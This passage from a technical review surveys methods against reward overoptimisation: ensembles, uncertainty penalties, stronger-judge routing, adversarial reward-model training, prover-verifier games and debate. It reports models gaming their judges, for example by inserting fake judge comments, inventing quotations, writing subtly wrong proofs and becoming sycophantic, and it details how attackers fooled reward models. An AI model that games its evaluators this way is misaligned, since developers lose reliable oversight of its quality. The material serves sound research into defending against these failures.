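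When β is very large, any change to p is penalised so heavily that Q stays equal to p, and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are barely penalised, so Q puts all its weight on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. Between these extremes, the formula expands into a series that begins with the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If p is a normal distribution, the remaining terms are zero and the variance penalty is exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

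The table compares the full formula with the variance penalty for answer A.

| β | Full formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.54 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives A a score below the lowest any judge gave it, which is more pessimistic than the scores can justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because one very low score can dominate the full formula and the later terms of the series are hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71 percent when estimated from five scores.

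They use the same β here as in the KL penalty on the generator, so the developer doesn't have to tune λ separately. They acknowledge that the two values could differ, since one limits changes to the generator and the other sets how cautiously to treat the reward.

The formula doesn't correct errors in p, so it needs calibrated uncertainty. For answer C, p puts all its weight on 0.95, so the formula returns 0.95 for every β. If the scores spread only half as widely as the judges' real errors, the variance penalty is a quarter of what it should be. A developer could correct a constant shortfall by raising λ, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned values of λ already do this. But no single λ can correct a shortfall that is largest on the outputs that fool the judges.

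The paper attributes part of the problem to training labels, which record a narrow preference and a near-certain one in the same way. It suggests including people's confidence in the labels and training with the Brier score. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether this would make the penalty more effective.

### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setup much like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The ensemble had five smaller reward models, trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people.

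With best-of-N and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules gave a higher final gold score than a single reward model. The gain was about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation even at N = 12,500. The mean overoptimised with noisy labels, because a high enough score from one faulty member can still raise the average.

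Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training on human feedback. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which reduced the final gold score considerably.

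With noisy labels, the members' disagreement, measured by the variance of their scores, grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule but only about 20 percent under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The generator trained on the mean had moved towards outputs that some members overrated, and the penalty mostly prevented this.

Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models or more training data. However, this setup favours ensembles because a model supplied all the labels, and reversing some at random adds errors with no pattern. People's preferences can have consistent biases, which every member then learns.

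### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks, and their results were less encouraging. They wanted to know how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model into five separate reward models, making 25 per size.

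The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the outputs of optimisation. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different best-of-16 winners more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant answers. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more and also overrated each other's winners more. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning, like the one Coste and colleagues used, therefore misses errors that come from pretraining.

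The results of best-of-N selection fit this. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model to compare the selected summaries with the original generator's. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model made the selection, the selected summaries won 85.3 percent of the time. They won 87.3 percent of the time with an ensemble of models that size whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90 percent with one whose members were pretrained separately.

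In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so they could share errors. A second evaluation with PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

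The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall than the alternatives. Hahami and colleagues' explanation is that the minimum discards every score but the lowest, which is a poor guide when the ensemble is small or its members are very similar.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that even the ensembles with different pretraining had rewarded:

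- About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data looked like lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the generator's answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters that they shared with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.
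- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

Training against individual members produced the same habits, so the members' disagreement offered little protection. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for pairs that are hard to tell apart but underestimate it far from the training data. The members learned similar trends from the same examples and extend them in the same direction. Optimisation moves the generator's outputs into the region far from the training data.

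### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five separate reward models take about five times as much computation to run as one, and pretraining each from scratch takes far more. An ensemble needs less computation if its members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training against it with PPO led to less overoptimisation than training with a single output layer.

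Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built an ensemble of reward models using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, often with less than 1 percent as many parameters. The members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too alike to measure uncertainty well, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes the members' matrices apart. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the members' scores, compared it with the average uncertainty of earlier outputs, and then subtracted a multiple of it from the reward.

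They argue that a KL penalty is too weak without an uncertainty penalty. If training has lowered a bad answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, the logarithm in the KL penalty is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a small bonus whenever the generator writes that answer. An uncertainty penalty can still lower the reward if the ensemble disagrees about the answer. But ensemble members with different matrices can still make the same errors, and they all rely on the same pretrained model.

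*Last-layer* methods use a single network and treat only its final layer's weights as uncertain. The network represents each answer as a list of features, φ. After training, a matrix Σ describes how uncertain the weights still are, and the variance of the reward is φᵀΣφ. This variance is larger for combinations of features that the training data covered poorly. Hahami and colleagues favour this approach because it requires only one run of the network and gives a normal distribution, for which the variance penalty is exact. But a false answer with the same features as good training answers would still get a low variance.

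The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* of Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) learns uncertainty from preference data. It gives each answer's score a mean and a standard deviation, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible gaps between two answers' scores. A gap of 2 points normally means 88 percent confidence that the higher-scoring answer is better. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the confidence falls to about 72 percent. Training can therefore reduce the loss from a wrong prediction by increasing the standard deviation.

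Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation itself as the penalty. They measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The method then subtracts the average overlap, multiplied by λ, from the mean reward. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, the model chose the right answer 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for an ordinary reward model and 84.8 percent for the mean of a five-model ensemble. Its uncertainty was also higher for mathematics, legal questions and other languages than for ordinary chat, while disagreement within the ensemble was about the same for all of them. In reinforcement learning, the generator kept improving for longer with this model than with an ordinary reward model, where its win rate peaked at around step 600.

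The overlap has a weakness when a generator is exploiting the judge, because an answer with an unusually high score gets a smaller penalty, at least until other answers reach similar scores. If two answers have the same mean score and a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1. If one answer's mean score is 4 points higher, the overlap is only 0.14.

Another of their tests shows why a model can be confidently wrong. As they reversed more of the training labels, the model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell because the reversed preference had become the consistent one. A reward model trained on consistently biased preferences can be just as confident in the bias.

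*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalises unusual answers instead of measuring disagreement. Its reward model compresses each answer into a small set of features, and training favours keeping only what helps predict people's preferences. The researchers then measure how far an answer lies from the starting generator's answers in this compressed space. They use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the starting generator's answers vary little. The reward is the model's score minus a multiple of this distance.

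Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently far from the starting generator's answers, while the trained generator's other answers stayed close to them. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers 45.5 percent of the time and the minimum rule's answers 16.7 percent of the time. The rest were ties. GPT-4 both identified the hacking and judged the comparisons, so neither result would reveal an exploit that fooled it.

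### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

When a judge is unsure about an answer, a developer can consult a stronger judge instead of lowering the reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. Their reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compares two answers and estimates the gap between their rewards. Estimating the gap avoids the arbitrary constants in separate scores, which can make equivalent reward models appear to disagree.

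A last-layer method gives each comparison an uncertainty u. If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair. Otherwise, the reward model's estimate is used. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, where style is a misleading clue. It also shows accuracy when the same number of pairs for DeepSeek-R1 are chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
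|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 worked better than sending random ones, so u helps identify where the reward model is wrong. It was also faster than sending every pair. Judging RM-Bench took 3,007 seconds when 44.1 percent of the pairs went to DeepSeek-R1 and 5,642 seconds when all of them did.

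The remaining gap in accuracy gives a minimum for the number of confident errors. When 44.1 percent of RM-Bench pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was still 6.2 percentage points lower than when all of them were sent. So on at least 6 percent of all pairs, the reward model made an error that DeepSeek-R1 would have corrected, but u was too low for the pair to be sent. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the gap was 13.6 points.

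These errors stay hidden because u measures how unfamiliar a pair is, and a reward model can be wrong about familiar pairs too. If it learned from its training data to prefer a certain style, a bad answer in that style resembles many examples it has seen. Lowering the threshold sends more errors to the stronger judge, but the most confident ones are sent last. No rule based on disagreement would send answer C in the earlier example. Training could therefore favour confident errors, because a generator that exploits an uncertain error loses the reward once the stronger judge corrects it.

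The gains in actual training were small. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 24.5 percent before training, 28.1 percent after training with the reward model alone, and 29.8 percent when 18.3 percent of the pairs went to DeepSeek-R1. Sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5 percent. But sending 6.4 percent of pairs at random gave 26.5 percent, less than sending none, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

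The stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, also needs to be reliable. Xu and colleagues treat its verdict as almost certain unless it declares a tie, so an answer that fools it could earn a higher reward than one that narrowly fools the reward model.

### Good answers that look unusual

Penalising uncertainty also lowers the reward for good answers that some judges underrate. Answer A may be excellent, and the fifth judge may be wrong about it. Suppose A deserves either the 0.9 that four judges gave it or 0.1. Then A is better than B on average if the four are right more than 75 percent of the time.

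That condition may hold early in training and fail later. At first, most answers that four out of five judges like may well be good. After many steps, the generator has had time to find outputs that fool four judges, so the majority becomes less reliable. The penalty can therefore reduce quality early in training but protect it later.

Experiments differ on how much caution reduces performance. Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum rule can reduce it, but in their reinforcement learning runs the rule always did at least as well as a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues usually found no benefit from rules more cautious than taking the mean. Both groups compare average quality, which could hide losses on rare kinds of good answer.

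Some disagreement also reflects differences in taste. If half of people like a blunt reply and half dislike it, more data won't resolve the disagreement, and a penalty favours a bland reply that nobody minds. Xu and colleagues therefore separate this irreducible uncertainty from uncertainty caused by too little training data, and use only the second kind to decide which pairs to send. Sun and colleagues penalise both kinds.

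A better measure of unusualness may reduce this drawback. Miao and colleagues argue that a KL penalty restricts the generator too much because it applies to every token, including harmless changes of wording. They compared it with their distance penalty, using the same reward model. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred answers from the generator trained with the distance penalty 57 percent of the time and answers from the one trained with the KL penalty 13 percent of the time. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were much closer, at 30 and 24 percent. However, a good answer unlike anything the starting generator writes could still be far from that generator's answers in the compressed space and lose reward.

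Sending answers the judge is unsure about to a stronger judge is fairer than penalising them, because good answers can still earn their full reward. Where that is too expensive, a developer could penalise answers only when disagreement is strong, since there is evidence that only strong disagreement predicts quality.

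## Training the judge or an opponent against the generator

Penalising uncertain scores does not correct the judge's errors. A developer can instead look for outputs that fool the judge and retrain it on them, or train a second model to criticise each output before the judge scores it. Both methods use some of the optimisation to expose bad outputs.

### When disagreement predicts quality

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that only strong disagreement between reward models predicts quality. They trained two reward models on labels from the same gold model, changing only the random seed, and compared the models' disagreement about each output with its gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary outputs from the starting generator and −0.70 on outputs from a generator trained to make the two models disagree.

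The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line prediction explains, so disagreement explained about 0.25 percent of the variation in quality among ordinary outputs and about half among adversarial ones. Early in training, a penalty on disagreement therefore mostly adds noise to the reward. It becomes useful only if the generator starts writing outputs as unusual as the adversarial ones. This may be one reason Eisenstein and colleagues usually saw no benefit from rules more cautious than taking the mean.

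The second correlation warrants some caution because the sample probably contains few outputs that fooled both models. Bukharin and colleagues produced the adversarial outputs by driving the models' scores apart. The paper also uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and a weighted gap between the scores, and it doesn't make clear which one the correlations describe.

### Training a reward model on outputs that fool it

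The same team's method, *Adv-RM*, creates training data from disagreement between two reward models. One is the target, which the developer wants to harden, and the other is used for comparison. Their scores must be on the same scale.

1. Train an attacker, which starts as a copy of an ordinary generator. If the target scores an output above the ordinary generator's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus λ times the second model's score. Otherwise, the attacker gets a much lower reward.
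2. Keep only the outputs that the target scores above that average and for which the gap between the models is unusually large, at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average gap for ordinary outputs.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary output that the target also scores above average, and label the attacker's output as the worse of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train the target again from scratch.
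5. Train a new attacker against the new target.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ between 8 and 12. The attacker's reward is the first model's score minus λ times the second model's score. Suppose the two models score one output at 5 and 2, and another at 1 and −1. With λ = 1, the attacker would get 3 for the first output and 2 for the other, so it would learn to write outputs that both models score highly. With λ = 10, it would get −15 for the first and 11 for the other, so it would learn to write outputs that the second model scores low. When the researchers weighted the models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 16 percent.

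The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the target reward model scored the output above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On new prompts, the attack succeeded every time. Outputs from a generator simply trained for too long against the same reward model met this standard only 1 percent of the time.

The attack also worked on three much larger public reward models. The table shows how often people and two AI judges disagreed with the target model by preferring the other output in the pair.

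| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People evaluated only 50 pairs for each attack method, so their figures are approximate. The low 24 percent figure may mean that the attacks fooled Llama 405B as well. Each target had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

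After two rounds of hardening, the attack no longer succeeded. However, Bukharin and colleagues hardened only their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, so the larger ones might need more rounds. A different kind of attacker, or the same kind with a different second model, might also still succeed.

A generator stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many training steps when trained against a hardened reward model instead of an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with the mean of an ensemble's scores, or with that mean minus the standard deviation. But the highest gold score improved only slightly, so the main benefit is that a developer has more time to stop training before quality falls.

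Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacker's outputs are too similar. The method also takes three times as much computation as ordinary training, 672 GPU hours compared with 224. Each round of hardening requires a new attacker and a new reward model, which together take another 224 GPU hours.

Adv-RM can't find errors that both reward models share, because the attacker gets no reward for an output that the second model also overrates. The generator can still find such an output later, so the second model should be as independent of the target model as possible. But in the experiments with a gold model, the two differed only in random seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that reward models with the same pretraining share many errors.

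Adv-RM's automatic labels can also mark a good output as bad if the second model underrates it, and nobody checks them. In the human evaluation, people didn't prefer the ordinary output in 17 percent of the pairs for one Nemotron model and 21 percent for the other. A target that learns from such pairs may pick up the second model's mistakes.

Other methods of adversarial training have had similar benefits. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), generators trained against hardened reward models tended to stay closer to their starting versions, and an AI judge preferred their answers. Increasing the adversarial training strength from medium to high did not significantly change these preferences.

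In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Exploitation also spread between domains, as a model that had learned to game coding tasks became more sycophantic.

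### Hardening a judge against empty answers

A developer who already knows what kind of output fools a judge can train the judge on examples of it, without training an attacker. Zhao and colleagues wanted a judge that would reject the content-free replies that had ruined their training run. They started with 160,000 examples of judging, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. For 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer with its reasoning, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it as wrong. This sentence typically restates the task without solving any of it.

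They fine-tuned judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples, then tested them on ten content-free replies that did not appear in the new data. The table shows the average false-positive rate across all replies and five datasets, and the highest rate for any one reply on any one dataset.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
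| Qwen2.5-7B, original examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with truncated answers | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the drop in the average came from the original examples. The truncated answers had a larger effect on the highest rate, which matters more in training because a generator needs only one reply that works.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had accepted the empty openings, provided the verdicts in the original examples. The smaller judges learned from its verdicts on ordinary answers without acquiring this weakness. But fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' judge easier to fool, so a developer has to test whether fine-tuning makes a judge more robust.

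Hardening barely changed the judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, although the added examples were all labelled as wrong and could have made it reject too much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 0.90 when trained with the truncated answers and 0.91 when trained without them, compared with 0.80 before any fine-tuning.

The hardened judges also rejected lone symbols and openings in other languages, although the added examples were all full sentences. But all of these replies lack content, so the test is weak evidence of how the judges would handle a polished wrong solution. The test also used fixed replies, while a generator in training can switch to another pattern, as in the blocking experiment by Lyu and colleagues. Their exposure measure could help a developer decide which failures to add to the training data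 first.

### A model that learns to write convincing wrong answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had already trained an attacker and a judge in alternation. The judge, or *verifier*, was a small model that scored solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model, the *prover*, wrote the solutions and earned rewards when the verifier scored them highly, provided that they were correct according to the answer key in its helpful role, or wrong in its sneaky role.

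In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then trained the prover against this verifier. Including the old solutions keeps each new verifier resistant to earlier tricks.

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones. Its early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones had a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem.

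Because the two roles shared parameters, Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separate provers that had only the sneaky role. Whether these attacks succeeded depended on the verifier's size, measured by its pretraining compute. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round.

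A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. If they are right, this is a further problem for self-training. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation also failed, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions.

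The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than a prover trained only to get the right answer. People could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. Late in training, the solutions from the prover trained only for correctness were largely unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately.

This method needs known answers to tell the two roles apart. Adv-RM uses the second reward model instead, so it works on tasks without known answers but misses errors that both models share.

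### A critic that argues before the verdict

*Debate* gives the judge more information instead of retraining it. One model answers a question, another argues against the answer, and the judge reads both before deciding. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to debate made the judge more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate also stops a generator from exploiting the judge during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

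The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class generator on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it, as would happen if a developer used an older model to supervise a newer one.

The same model played generator and critic, with different prompts. The generator reasoned privately and then wrote a solution. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times, and the generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic received the remaining share, so if six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

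Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with two kinds of training without a critic. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the reward came from the answer key. Neither debate training nor the baseline used the answer key, so it could serve as an independent check on both.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). If TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers, then

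MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 54 of these and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.66. If training leads it to accept 58 right answers and 30 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.33, even though it now rejects fewer right answers.

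In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and remained near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that and the baseline.

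The stability matters more than the slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. In the baseline, a developer who trained too long would have lost much of the improvement.

The baseline generator learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90 percent of its outputs had them by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The generator trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

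The size of the effect is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each debate batch trained the generator to write solutions. At the same step, the generator had therefore received less training against the judge than in the baseline, which may account for part of the delay in reward hacking. The results come from four debate runs with different settings, three baseline runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

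An experiment with a fifth of the data suggests why reward hacking is so hard to avoid. The smaller dataset hurt performance on new problems much more when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a way of fooling the judge carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. One exploit may work on almost any problem, while solving problems correctly takes a different method for each kind, so a few vulnerable prompts could have a large effect.

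### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also earns its reward from the judge, so it too can learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. If the judge rejects right and wrong answers alike, the generator gains nothing from being right. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which discusses the paper of the same title.

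Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalising longer ones. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, critics used bold text and emphatic language, and complained about unimportant ambiguities in the problem.

One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. By the end of training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts, because only the reward affected what they learned.

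Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic isn't necessarily a problem, because the developer discards the critic after training and uses only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues a case whatever the facts. Training with such a critic works as long as critiques of wrong answers persuade the judge more often than critiques of right ones, so that right answers still earn more reward. The unrestricted critic did not meet this condition.

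Debate also helped a weaker judge, but the judge needed more rounds. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the generator had misread the problem. When the generator could write a rebuttal, the judge stayed reliable for longer, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with one critique. Adding a rebuttal did not improve results with the standard judge.

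Debate did no better than the baseline when the critic was a fixed model or when the judge could declare a draw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. Other research they discuss is less favourable to this view. In an experiment that used best-of-N instead of training, optimising the critic added little. In another, with a generator that could already solve most of its problems, debate raised accuracy but the critic exploited the judge increasingly often.

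*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate reliably helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Neither the judge's general ability nor the difference between how well the critic solves problems and how well it checks them predicted whether debate would help. Developers who have some labelled answers can therefore compare the critic with the judge before training. The evidence comes from two kinds of task, coding and visual puzzles, which differ greatly in difficulty, so the effect of the critic's advantage is hard to separate from that of broader differences in capability.

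Knowing the correct answer may not be enough for a critic to learn to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to learn from, or may too rarely change its initial verdict.

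### Letting an outside check settle the dispute

A critic can't win by persuasion if something other than a judge decides whether its criticism is correct. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to outputs that must meet many requirements at once. The critic reads an output and names one specific thing that is probably wrong, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that would make a program fail. An external *validator* then checks only that point. If the criticism is right, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

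Let R(c) be 1 if an output meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The output is fully correct only if the lowest R(c) is 1. Finding the lowest value normally means checking every requirement, which is expensive for a long text and impossible for a program with endless possible inputs. A perfect critic would always name a requirement that the output fails, if there is one, so a single check would be enough. Training therefore looks for a generator that does well even against the best critic:

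maximise over generators, minimise over critics: average of R(c)

In practice, a critic sometimes flags a correct part of an output and misses the actual errors. The generator then earns the full reward for a flawed output, so each such miss is a false positive for the method. A generator can learn to make errors that the critic overlooks.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight-sentence biographies and compared it with checking every claim. The validator was FactScore, an automatic tool that checks claims against Wikipedia and gives the share that are correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

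| Training method | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Adversarial critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7, and the biographies were slightly more accurate but contained slightly fewer correct claims. Checking claims at random would be much less efficient, because only about one claim in nine in the final biographies was wrong and most checks would find no error. FactScore both provided the rewards and measured the results, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the generator learned to exploit FactScore.

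On separate programming benchmarks, the gains were smaller. Training with the critic on 2,000 problems raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6 percent. Training on the results of existing unit tests raised it to 55.9 percent and used about 22,000 problems.

Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that didn't learn. In programming, the share of this fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The generator scored 92.1 percent on HumanEval, a common programming test, with the fixed critic and 93.3 percent with the learning one, a difference of only two of the test's 164 problems. The decline in the fixed critic's test cases is better evidence that a generator adapts to a fixed critic as it does to a fixed judge.

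In the biographies, the generator trained with the fixed critic got a higher share of its claims right by making fewer of them. With Qwen3-4B, 82.5 percent of its claims were correct, compared with 81.7 percent with the learning critic. But its biographies contained only 17.8 correct claims on average, down from 19.6 before training, while those written with the learning critic contained 21.6. A developer who looks only at the share of correct claims would therefore choose the wrong critic. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the generator made fewer claims when they rewarded summaries for factual accuracy.

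The validator has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims fell to 60.7 percent, below the 61.9 percent before training. Random verdicts are an extreme case, and the method still worked when the validator for the programs was imperfect. But a validator with a consistent error could repeatedly reward the critic for the same kind of false criticism.

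### What each method needs

The methods differ mostly in what they use in place of a judge's unsupported opinion.

| Method | What the developer must have | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model with different errors | Both models overrate the same output |
| Training on known failures | Examples of the failure, with reliable labels | The generator finds another kind of failure |
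| Prover-verifier game | Known answers, and a verifier of suitable size | The verifier is too weak, or too similar to the prover |
| Debate | A critic that knows more than the judge | The critic persuades the judge with bad arguments |
| Adversarial critic | A validator for individual claims or tests | The critic misses errors, or the validator makes them |

If a developer knows the answers to all the training questions, rewarding correct answers directly is simpler and, in the debate experiment, worked better. A prover-verifier game is worth the extra effort when people need to follow the solutions, or when the developer wants a robust verifier for later questions without known answers. A developer who knows the answers to only some of the questions could use them to make the judge harder to fool or to test whether a critic is good enough.

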